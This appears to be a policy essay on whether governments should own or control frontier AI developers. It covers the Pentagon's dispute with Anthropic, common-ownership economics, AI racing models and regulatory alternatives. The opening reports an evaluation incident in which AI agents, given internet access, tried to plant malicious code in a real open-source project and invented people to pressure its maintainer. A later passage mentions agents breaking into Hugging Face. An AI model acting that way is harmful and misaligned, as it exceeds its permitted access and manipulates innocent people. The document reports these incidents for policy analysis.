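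The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests other developers' models and does not build its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project and had invented people online to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 cases of unauthorised behaviour.

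AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to see what they could do. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that AISI announced the incident within a week and changed its testing rules. In October, AISI published a further investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had carried out the most serious attack. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. AISI reported no lasting harm.

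Neither a profit motive nor public service prevented a basic mistake in containing the agents. The public body announced its accident quickly, but it had less to lose, because it had no customers and could attribute part of the problem to Anthropic and OpenAI. A state-owned developer would have had to announce that its own product had failed.

The two organisations differed more in who could hold them to account. OpenAI faced outside investigators and a lawsuit from a state government. AISI mainly investigated itself, though it answers to ministers and Parliament. If the US government had owned OpenAI outright, California would have had much more trouble suing it, just as Ohio had trouble collecting fines from the Department of Energy.

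METR has called for independent investigators to have much more access after incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says they should be able to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. A public owner could order a laboratory to provide all this, but it could also classify the records.

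### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest evidence of what it wants from an AI developer. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

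Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems created a "significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also affected companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it could cost Anthropic far more than its own military contracts.

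Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted language about lawful uses but said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on the two blacklistings. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models'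 behaviour was one source of that risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign that they were hostile, and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling remained in force in the meantime.

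### Would a public owner make the same demands?

In demanding "any lawful use", the Pentagon was asking for what Hart calls residual control rights. The law leaves many uses of AI open. For example, American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers, and a model could combine millions of these records into a detailed picture of people's lives. Anthropic could refuse to help with this under its own terms, but the government would decide under the Pentagon's. A government that owned the whole company would already have that right.

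Anthropic also refused partly on safety grounds. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. If the government owned Anthropic, officials could overrule that judgement, and staff who disagreed could do little except resign. Nor could the laboratory go to court, because the August ruling protected a private company's freedom of speech, a right that a government agency does not have against its own government.

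The dispute gives good reason to expect that an administration like this one would remove limits on its own use of a laboratory it owned. It is much weaker evidence about how carefully the laboratory would test its models or protect them from theft, because the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to do less of either. In June 2026 the government even held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. It seems to have wanted powerful models for itself and fewer in foreign hands, which is compatible with strict security and slow public release.

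The effect would also depend on which part of the government held the shares. The Pentagon acted as a customer that wanted a product with fewer restrictions. Directors chosen by Bernie Sanders's proposed commission could have supported Anthropic's limits against the Pentagon, at least until the president dismissed the commissioners. If the Pentagon ran a nationalised laboratory, nobody there would have the job of refusing its demands.

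Private ownership also seems unlikely to protect such limits for long. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military work, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The government owned none of them. A large customer can get much of what it wants by offering contracts to whichever developer objects least. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, the Pentagon lost access to Claude but could still get AI elsewhere. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for such refusals. If the ruling stands, other developers will have less reason to refuse.

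### Foreign governments as shareholders

Foreign governments already own small parts of the leading American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC helped lead Anthropic's fundraising in February 2026, and Qatar's fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI the same month, shortly before xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX and those shares became SpaceX stock.

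These investors do not appear to control any of the companies, and some hold non-voting shares. For example, when a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a Mubadala company bought the largest block, which had no voting rights. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

Investors without voting rights can still influence a developer. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei explained why Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf after all. He wanted to give these investors no control, but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give them "some soft power" and make their later requests harder to refuse. A developer that spends billions of dollars on each new generation of models needs its investors to remain willing to pay for the next one. A passive stake held by the US government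 would bring similar influence, and the government can also offer contracts and permits.

The most visible effects so far are on where developers build data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42 and four other companies announced a large computing centre on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) on the UAE president's website. G42 does not own shares in OpenAI, but its chairman also chairs MGX, an OpenAI shareholder. In November 2025 xAI agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, which invested in xAI three months later.

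The developers may have chosen these sites for cheap energy and quick permits rather than to please investors. Either way, the choice affects both safety and labour standards. Models that run in another country need protection from that country's government as well as from criminals. Migrants do most of the construction work in the Gulf, where their right to stay usually depends on their employer.

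Norway's sovereign wealth fund is the clearest example of a state fund trying to improve a technology company's conduct. It owns about 1 per cent of many large American companies and publishes how it votes. In February 2024 it supported a proposal by an American trade union federation that Apple, which trains its own models, should report on how it used AI and what ethical rules it followed. The unions' concerns included discrimination and job losses. Apple's board opposed the proposal, which failed with 37.5 per cent of the vote.

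## What would be traded away in competition?

The Abu Dhabi investor MGX owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so when OpenAI wins a customer from Anthropic, MGX gains on one holding and loses on the other. A US public fund that held half of every large AI developer would be in the same position on a much larger scale. It would care less about which developer came first, and that might make them all more careful, but it would also have less reason to want them to compete on price and quality.

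Whether a company is publicly or privately owned doesn't determine how much competition it faces. Private shareholders owned AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone service until 1984. The Chinese government controls three mobile phone companies that compete for the same customers, though in 2004 it swapped senior executives among them. If the US government nationalised only OpenAI, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google. If it took a half stake in each of the three, the strength of competition would depend on how it used its votes.

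### How a race wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

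A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

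s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
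| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, which means skill matters more relative to risk-taking. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Information about how capable each team is makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Bernie Sanders's bill would put directors chosen by one commission on every developer's board. If those directors passed on what they learned to other developers, and the developers remained bitter rivals, the race could become more dangerous.

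The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a series of AI systems and often overtake each other. Still, people do seem to behave roughly as the model describes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which risky actions brought faster progress, and players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. A state laboratory that lagged behind private rivals might do the same.

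In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which three developers each choose their speed by deciding how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main example, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all kept to the common pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

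Those percentages are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and the benefit of delay depends on assuming that safety researchers learn quickly enough to make the extra time worthwhile. The reasons developers race are more informative. Each developer wants the commercial prize for arriving first and ignores the damage its haste could do to the others. An owner of all three would have neither motive. Gan also finds that one developer slowing down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. A golden share in a single company would have this weakness.

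### What a common owner would want

Common ownership means that one investor holds shares in several competing companies. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, set out the standard measure of its effect on what managers want. The measure, κ (kappa), is the value that a company's managers place on a dollar of a rival's profit, compared with a dollar of their own. For company f and rival g,

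κ = Σ γ(f,s) β(g,s) / Σ γ(f,s) β(f,s)

where each sum runs over all the shareholders s. The share of a company that a shareholder owns is β, and the shareholder's influence over its managers is γ. Researchers usually assume that influence is proportional to shares, so γ = β.

If a public fund owns half of each developer, and each developer's other half belongs to a different private investor, then κ = (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If 1,000 small investors share each private half instead, their squared holdings add up to almost nothing, so κ rises to 0.999.

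Suppose one developer can release a model early, which would earn it 10 but cost each of two rivals 8. If κ is 0.5, its managers value the release at 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 2 and go ahead, but if κ is close to 1, they value it at about −6 and wait. The table also includes a safety technique that would cost its inventor 3 to develop and share, and would save each rival 4.

| Who owns the developers | κ | Value of the early release | Value of sharing the safety technique |
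|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| Fund owns half, one private investor owns the rest of each | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fund owns half, many small investors own the rest | Nearly 1 | −6 | 5 |

Common ownership therefore discourages reckless releases and encourages safety research that others can use, but it discourages price cuts in the same way. If cutting prices would earn one developer 10 and cost each rival 8, the managers of a commonly owned developer would keep prices high, at customers' expense.

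The two models can be combined if managers care only about profit. A rival's success is then worth κ to them, so their enmity is 1 − κ. If a fund owned half of each of two developers, and a different investor owned the rest of each, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the racing table, that lowers the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero if nobody knows who is ahead, but only from 67 to 42 per cent if everybody does. However, enmity between developers also has non-financial causes. Some founders believe that their own company is the most likely to build AI safely, and a new shareholder would not change their minds.

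The most doubtful assumption is that the fund wants only returns. The commission in Sanders's bill would have to promote five public goals, including "fair competition" among AI companies. Suppose the early release would also give customers benefits worth 20 more than they paid and cause the public 5 in expected harm. A fund seeking returns would still value the release at −6 and object, while a commission that counted everyone's gains and losses would value it at 9 and allow it. The commission could also block a release that was very profitable but dangerous to outsiders, which a fund seeking returns would have no reason to do.

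The result also depends on how much influence the fund has. With a non-voting stake like the one the Trump administration has taken in SandboxAQ, γ is zero for the government, so κ is zero too. A voting stake of 5 per cent in each developer would give a κ of only 0.003 if a different investor held the other 95 per cent of each.

### Does common ownership soften competition in practice?

Index funds and other large investors own shares in many competing companies. *Common Ownership in America*, by the same three economists, calculated that the average κ implied by shareholdings in S&P 500 companies rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to about 0.7 in 2017. If managers acted on those weights, competition in America should have become much weaker.

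Economists disagree about whether common ownership has raised prices. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that it had raised US air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone later argued that this result came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure Azar and colleagues used, and not from common ownership. Backus and colleagues cite a study of retail banking that found no strong direct relationship between prices and κ, the weight a firm is assumed to give a rival's profits because they share owners. They also warn that a researcher who assumes the wrong kind of competition can find an effect on prices where there is none.

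This evidence concerns investors who typically own a few per cent of each company and rarely choose its directors. Sanders's fund would own half of each company and choose many of its directors, so doubts about whether index funds influence managers would hardly apply to it. However, an index fund has no legal duty to promote fair competition.

Common ownership may be better for research than for prices. Antón and colleagues found that it encourages companies to invent things when rivals can easily benefit from the invention, and discourages them when the invention mainly takes customers from rivals. Rivals can often benefit from safety techniques, whereas new chatbot features often mainly take customers from them, so a common owner might shift research towards safety.

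### The critics' case

The critics' best argument is that the government would own shares in companies it already regulates and buys from. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that its purchasing officials might favour the companies it had invested in, and that newer companies would find it harder to challenge them. They recall that journalists in the late 1990s and the 2000s took the dominance of Yahoo and MySpace for granted, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in those companies as champions. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also predicted "cronyism".

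The American Action Forum expects developers to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and to gain an advantage in winning federal contracts. Suppliers might then put more effort into their relationship with the White House than into their products. A safety rule that required $100 million of testing, for example, would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business, and it would be hard to tell whether the government had written it to protect the public or the value of its own shares.

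The R Street Institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board controlled American air routes and fares for four decades and let in no new major airline. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that it had become so protective of existing airlines that Congress should abolish it. But those airlines were private companies, which shows that regulators can come to protect an industry even when the government owns none of it. Avoiding public ownership of AI developers would therefore not be enough to prevent regulators from protecting them.

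The same institute gives a more recent case in which ownership did matter. The Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Critics see this as political interference in a business decision, but the intervention also kept steelworkers in their jobs, which is what supporters of public ownership hope a state shareholder will do.

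The likely degree of favouritism depends on how the government spreads its shares. If it owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain $50 million whenever $1 billion of value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but it would gain nothing if it owned half of both. Sanders's fund would also take half of any newcomer that grew large enough to be taxed, so it would have little financial reason to protect established developers from American challengers. The voluntary deals that Trump and Sam Altman prefer are therefore easier to criticise as favouritism than the compulsory tax that critics dislike most. But Sanders's fund would own none of DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it would profit if the government banned Chinese models.

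### Can a law forbid a common owner to coordinate?

The Clayton Act, one of America's main competition laws, bars a person from being a director of two competing companies. The American Action Forum argues that the fund's directors would create the problem the law is meant to prevent, because they would share one agenda and probably vote alike. It goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in rival companies. But competition authorities have argued that the Act can apply when one investor puts different people on the boards of competing companies.

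Sanders's bill tries to protect competition by banning coordination of the "competitive conduct" of rival companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every director has the same goals. The bill names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission could be given the job, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its members at will.

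A common owner can also weaken competition without coordinating the companies. The fund's directors might approve pay schemes that reward managers for steady profits rather than for taking customers from rivals. Even if each company adopted such a scheme for its own reasons, its managers would compete less aggressively.

The ban creates a dilemma for people who want public ownership for the sake of safety. If it works, the commission cannot arrange a joint slowdown, and developers keep most of their reasons to race. If it fails, the commission might slow the race but could also keep prices high. Congress could instead allow coordination on testing and security but not on prices. Release dates would be difficult to handle under such a rule, because delaying every new model by six weeks is a safety measure that also protects sales of the old ones.

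### Would innovation slow down?

The bill could discourage investment because a developer, even after paying the tax, would owe the fund a free share for every new share it sold. Suppose it sold $10 billion of shares to build a data centre that would add $15 billion to the company's value. The fund would get half of that $15 billion without paying anything, leaving the private shareholders, old and new, with $7.5 billion for the $10 billion they put in. They would refuse to invest unless the data centre added at least $20 billion.

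Developers could avoid this problem by borrowing or by reinvesting profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost as well as take half the gain. But few AI developers make large profits, and heavy debts would make it harder for a company to survive a long delay to a model. The tax would also discourage a $10 billion safety programme as much as a $10 billion data centre, if the developer had to sell shares to pay for it.

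Evidence from state-owned enterprises partly supports the critics. The R Street Institute quotes reports from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that found political interference makes such companies less efficient. Wei, Xie and Zhang reported in 2017 that Chinese state-owned companies received more subsidies for innovation than private ones but innovated less. The Swedish companies that became more productive after privatisation are further evidence for the critics' view.

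Electricity supports the critics' case less well. Jamasb and Pollitt found that electricity companies in several countries cut research spending after governments opened the industry to competition. In Britain, which also privatised its industry, companies at first filed more patents, but Jamasb and Pollitt worried that lower spending would eventually reduce the supply of new ideas. Competing companies could easily cut long-term research whose benefits spread to everyone, and much safety research is of this kind.

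AT&T's history suggests that newcomers matter more for innovation than who owns the dominant company. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor while AT&T was a private monopoly. In 1956 the US government made AT&T license its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, but only outside telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. A state that owned half of every big AI developer could do similar damage if it protected those developers from start-ups, and much less if it did not.

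None of these studies covers an industry where faster invention might itself be dangerous. In Gan's model, slowing AI down is the main way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Fewer employers to choose from

Competition between developers also protects their staff. When more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, the threat worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If one fund owned half of both companies and one hired the other's researchers, the fund would lose through the second company much of what it gained through the first. Its directors would therefore have a reason to discourage such offers.

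Google and Apple had an agreement not to recruit each other's staff while Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, sat on Apple's board from 2006 to 2009. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over such agreements, brought on behalf of about 64,000 workers. That was roughly $6,500 per worker before legal fees.

In Arnold's wage formula, a researcher's pay depends partly on what the researcher could expect to earn elsewhere. If a researcher brings in $2 million, has half of the bargaining power and could earn $1 million at a rival, the formula gives a salary of $1.5 million. If rivals stopped bidding and the next best job paid $400,000, the salary would fall to $1.2 million. Researchers would also find it harder to resign in protest if every possible employer had the same main shareholder.

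Data workers might gain from weaker competition. A developer that makes its suppliers pay better wages has higher costs than its rivals, which discourages it from acting first. A common owner could ask every developer to set the same minimum wage for suppliers, so that none was put at a disadvantage. The courts would have to decide whether this counted as coordinating "competitive conduct", which Sanders's bill forbids.

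### Rivals abroad

No American fund would own the Chinese developers, and they are close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

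These figures cover only published models. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If American developers have better unreleased models, their true lead is longer than 93 days. A Chinese developer could also have unreleased models.

A short delay would use up much of a lead this size. If a US fund made every American developer wait six weeks and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink from 93 days to 51. The slowdown in Gan's example lasts more than four years. An American government could not impose anything like it without falling behind, unless China agreed to slow down too.

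However, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American products. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. If American developers released less, Chinese developers might have less to copy. Delaying a release would therefore hurt a developer's competitive position less than delaying research, since the developer would keep its lead inside the laboratory. But the risks of theft and of accidents during internal use would remain.

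The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would give China the lead. This is plausible if the tax makes it much harder to raise money. But the institute treats state involvement itself as the handicap, which China's success makes doubtful. Roytburg describes Chinese developers as relying on their government for computing power while still competing for investors and customers.

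American companies might also try to leave. The U.S. Senate bill would treat a foreign company that took over an American AI developer as American for tax purposes if the developer's old shareholders then owned more than half of it. It would do the same if managers ran the company mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. An exception covers companies with substantial business in their new home country. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to escape by moving its headquarters to Dublin on paper, but they would not stop 50 researchers from resigning to start a company in London. Anyone who needed large American data centres would still find it hard to leave, and export controls could limit what they took with them.

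### A single national project

A government could end the race at home by merging all the leading developers into one project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of competing teams. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work.

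In the racing model, such a project would not make anyone safer if it halved the number of teams but doubled the enmity between them. Suppose that three American teams and one Chinese team are racing with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, and none knows how capable any team is. The formula gives a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 4), or 0.5. Merging the American teams would leave two teams and remove the danger if nothing else changed. But if China saw the merger as a bid for military dominance and enmity rose to 1, safety would be 1/(1 × 2), again 0.5.

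The Manhattan Project gives reason to worry. This secret national project removed competition between American laboratories, but it continued after its original rival dropped out and did not keep its lead for long. Fear of a German bomb drove many of its scientists, but when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one, only the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

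*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have a single project, but warns that a careless one could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. It proposes that researchers as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause, that staff should have a formal way to dissent anonymously, and that Congress should create a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the training of a new model. It also recommends that the project remain willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if it finds no safe way to do so.

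A single project would make some of these measures easier. It could pause without losing customers to another American company, and the government could guard one set of models more closely than five. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report concluding that, without state help, private developers may be unable to keep determined foreign governments from stealing their models. But a spy who got into the project would find everything in one place.

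The greatest drawback would be the concentration of power. With several developers, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and its staff could look for work elsewhere, while outsiders could compare one developer's safety record with another's. A single project would leave no American rival to expose its mistakes or hire the people who objected to them. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an attempt by insiders to seize power among the emergencies to plan for, and relies on the expert board as a check. If the courts decided that the board was exercising executive power, the president could dismiss any members who resisted.

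The government might not have to buy the companies to end competition at the frontier. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and make companies accept national defence contracts. If the courts allowed it, a president could direct most of the country's AI chips to one project, leaving the other developers privately owned but unable to train leading models.

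## Could the same protections be had without ownership?

A government can keep a dangerous product off the market without owning any part of the company that makes it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Supporters of public ownership hope it would let the government stop a dangerous AI release, see what happens inside the laboratories, and improve the treatment of staff and data workers. If a law, a contract or a new way of choosing directors could do the same, the government could avoid most of the costs of buying or seizing shares.

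### Stopping a dangerous release

The FDA's best-known refusal to approve a drug was based on ambiguous evidence. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, one of its reviewers, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The company could start selling the drug unless she objected within 60 days. She thought the safety data were poor and kept sending the application back and asking for more. The next year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

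A regulator whose approval a company needs can act on a suspicion that no rule anticipated, as Kelsey did and as an owner can. A licence for AI models would work much like a golden share with a veto over releases, but it would apply to every developer selling in the country, including foreign ones. But a company can challenge a regulator's refusal in court, so the regulator needs better reasons than an owner does.

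The United States has no such licence for AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that followed, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework, but cannot block a model's release. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

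The EU has stronger powers. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

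Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A developer might accept that fine to release a model early, but a recall would also cost it future sales in Europe.

Even these powers might not help in the earlier example of an ambiguous test result a week before release. The Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission would have to learn of the test and act within days. The Commission also has no power over sales outside the EU, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public.

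The EU's AI rules would still apply if an AI developer were nationalised. The European Commission counts public authorities and agencies as providers of AI models, so a US government laboratory that offered its models in Europe would be subject to a regulator that the US government did not control.

### Seeing inside the company

Supporters of ownership argue that regulators learn about problems too late, but company directors can learn about them just as late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

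Regulators can also work inside a company they do not own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*, and can test models itself or have independent experts do it. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its main weakness is its small size. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people, so stationing six inspectors at each of six companies would take the whole unit.

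The White House accord of September 2026 relies on companies to arrange their own inspection. It calls for internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino). A company that ignores the accord faces no stated penalty, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

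In early December the six companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also have to start before there are any standards to audit against.

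Developers had made similar promises before. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records a commitment to have insiders and outsiders test new models for biological, cyber and other dangers. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the new pact lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that an auditor's findings can depend on who hires them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to have their pollution audited. Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per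 cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. A government could assign AI auditors in the same way without owning shares in the developers.

| | Can it stop a release? | Who inspects? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer, which reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | The AI Office or its experts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
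| White House accord | No | An auditor the developer hires | None stated |

### Giving workers a vote

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks outside regulation will always struggle with AI, because the technology keeps changing and insiders learn much more about it, much earlier. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she proposes giving employees their own elected chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and the employees could veto the company's main strategic decisions. If a release counted as a main strategic decision, employees could hold back the model in the earlier example, and some of their representatives might have run the tests themselves.

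But many AI researchers own shares in their employer, so they may both know the most about the danger and lose the most from a delay. If a delay cut a developer's value by 10 per cent, an engineer with $2 million in its shares would lose $200,000. Under Bernie Sanders's fund, the same fall at a $1 trillion company would take about $150 off the value of each American's share. When OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023, many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

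Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* raises a different objection. It argues that decision-making power should depend on who is affected and how deeply, rather than being left to engineers or elected officials. People whose jobs AI threatens may be the largest affected group, and most would have no vote in Ferreras's chamber. Data workers employed by contractors might not have one either.

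The best evidence on how worker-elected directors affect staff comes from Germany. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The government then dropped the rule for new companies but kept it for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors did not raise pay, but their companies invested more in buildings and equipment and outsourced less work. A study of a similar reform in Finland found at most small improvements in job security, health and satisfaction.

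These results suggest that a few seats on the board would do little for researchers' pay. The fall in outsourcing is more interesting, because a developer that outsourced less might employ more of its data workers directly. Neither study covers a veto like the one Ferreras wants or measures harm to the public.

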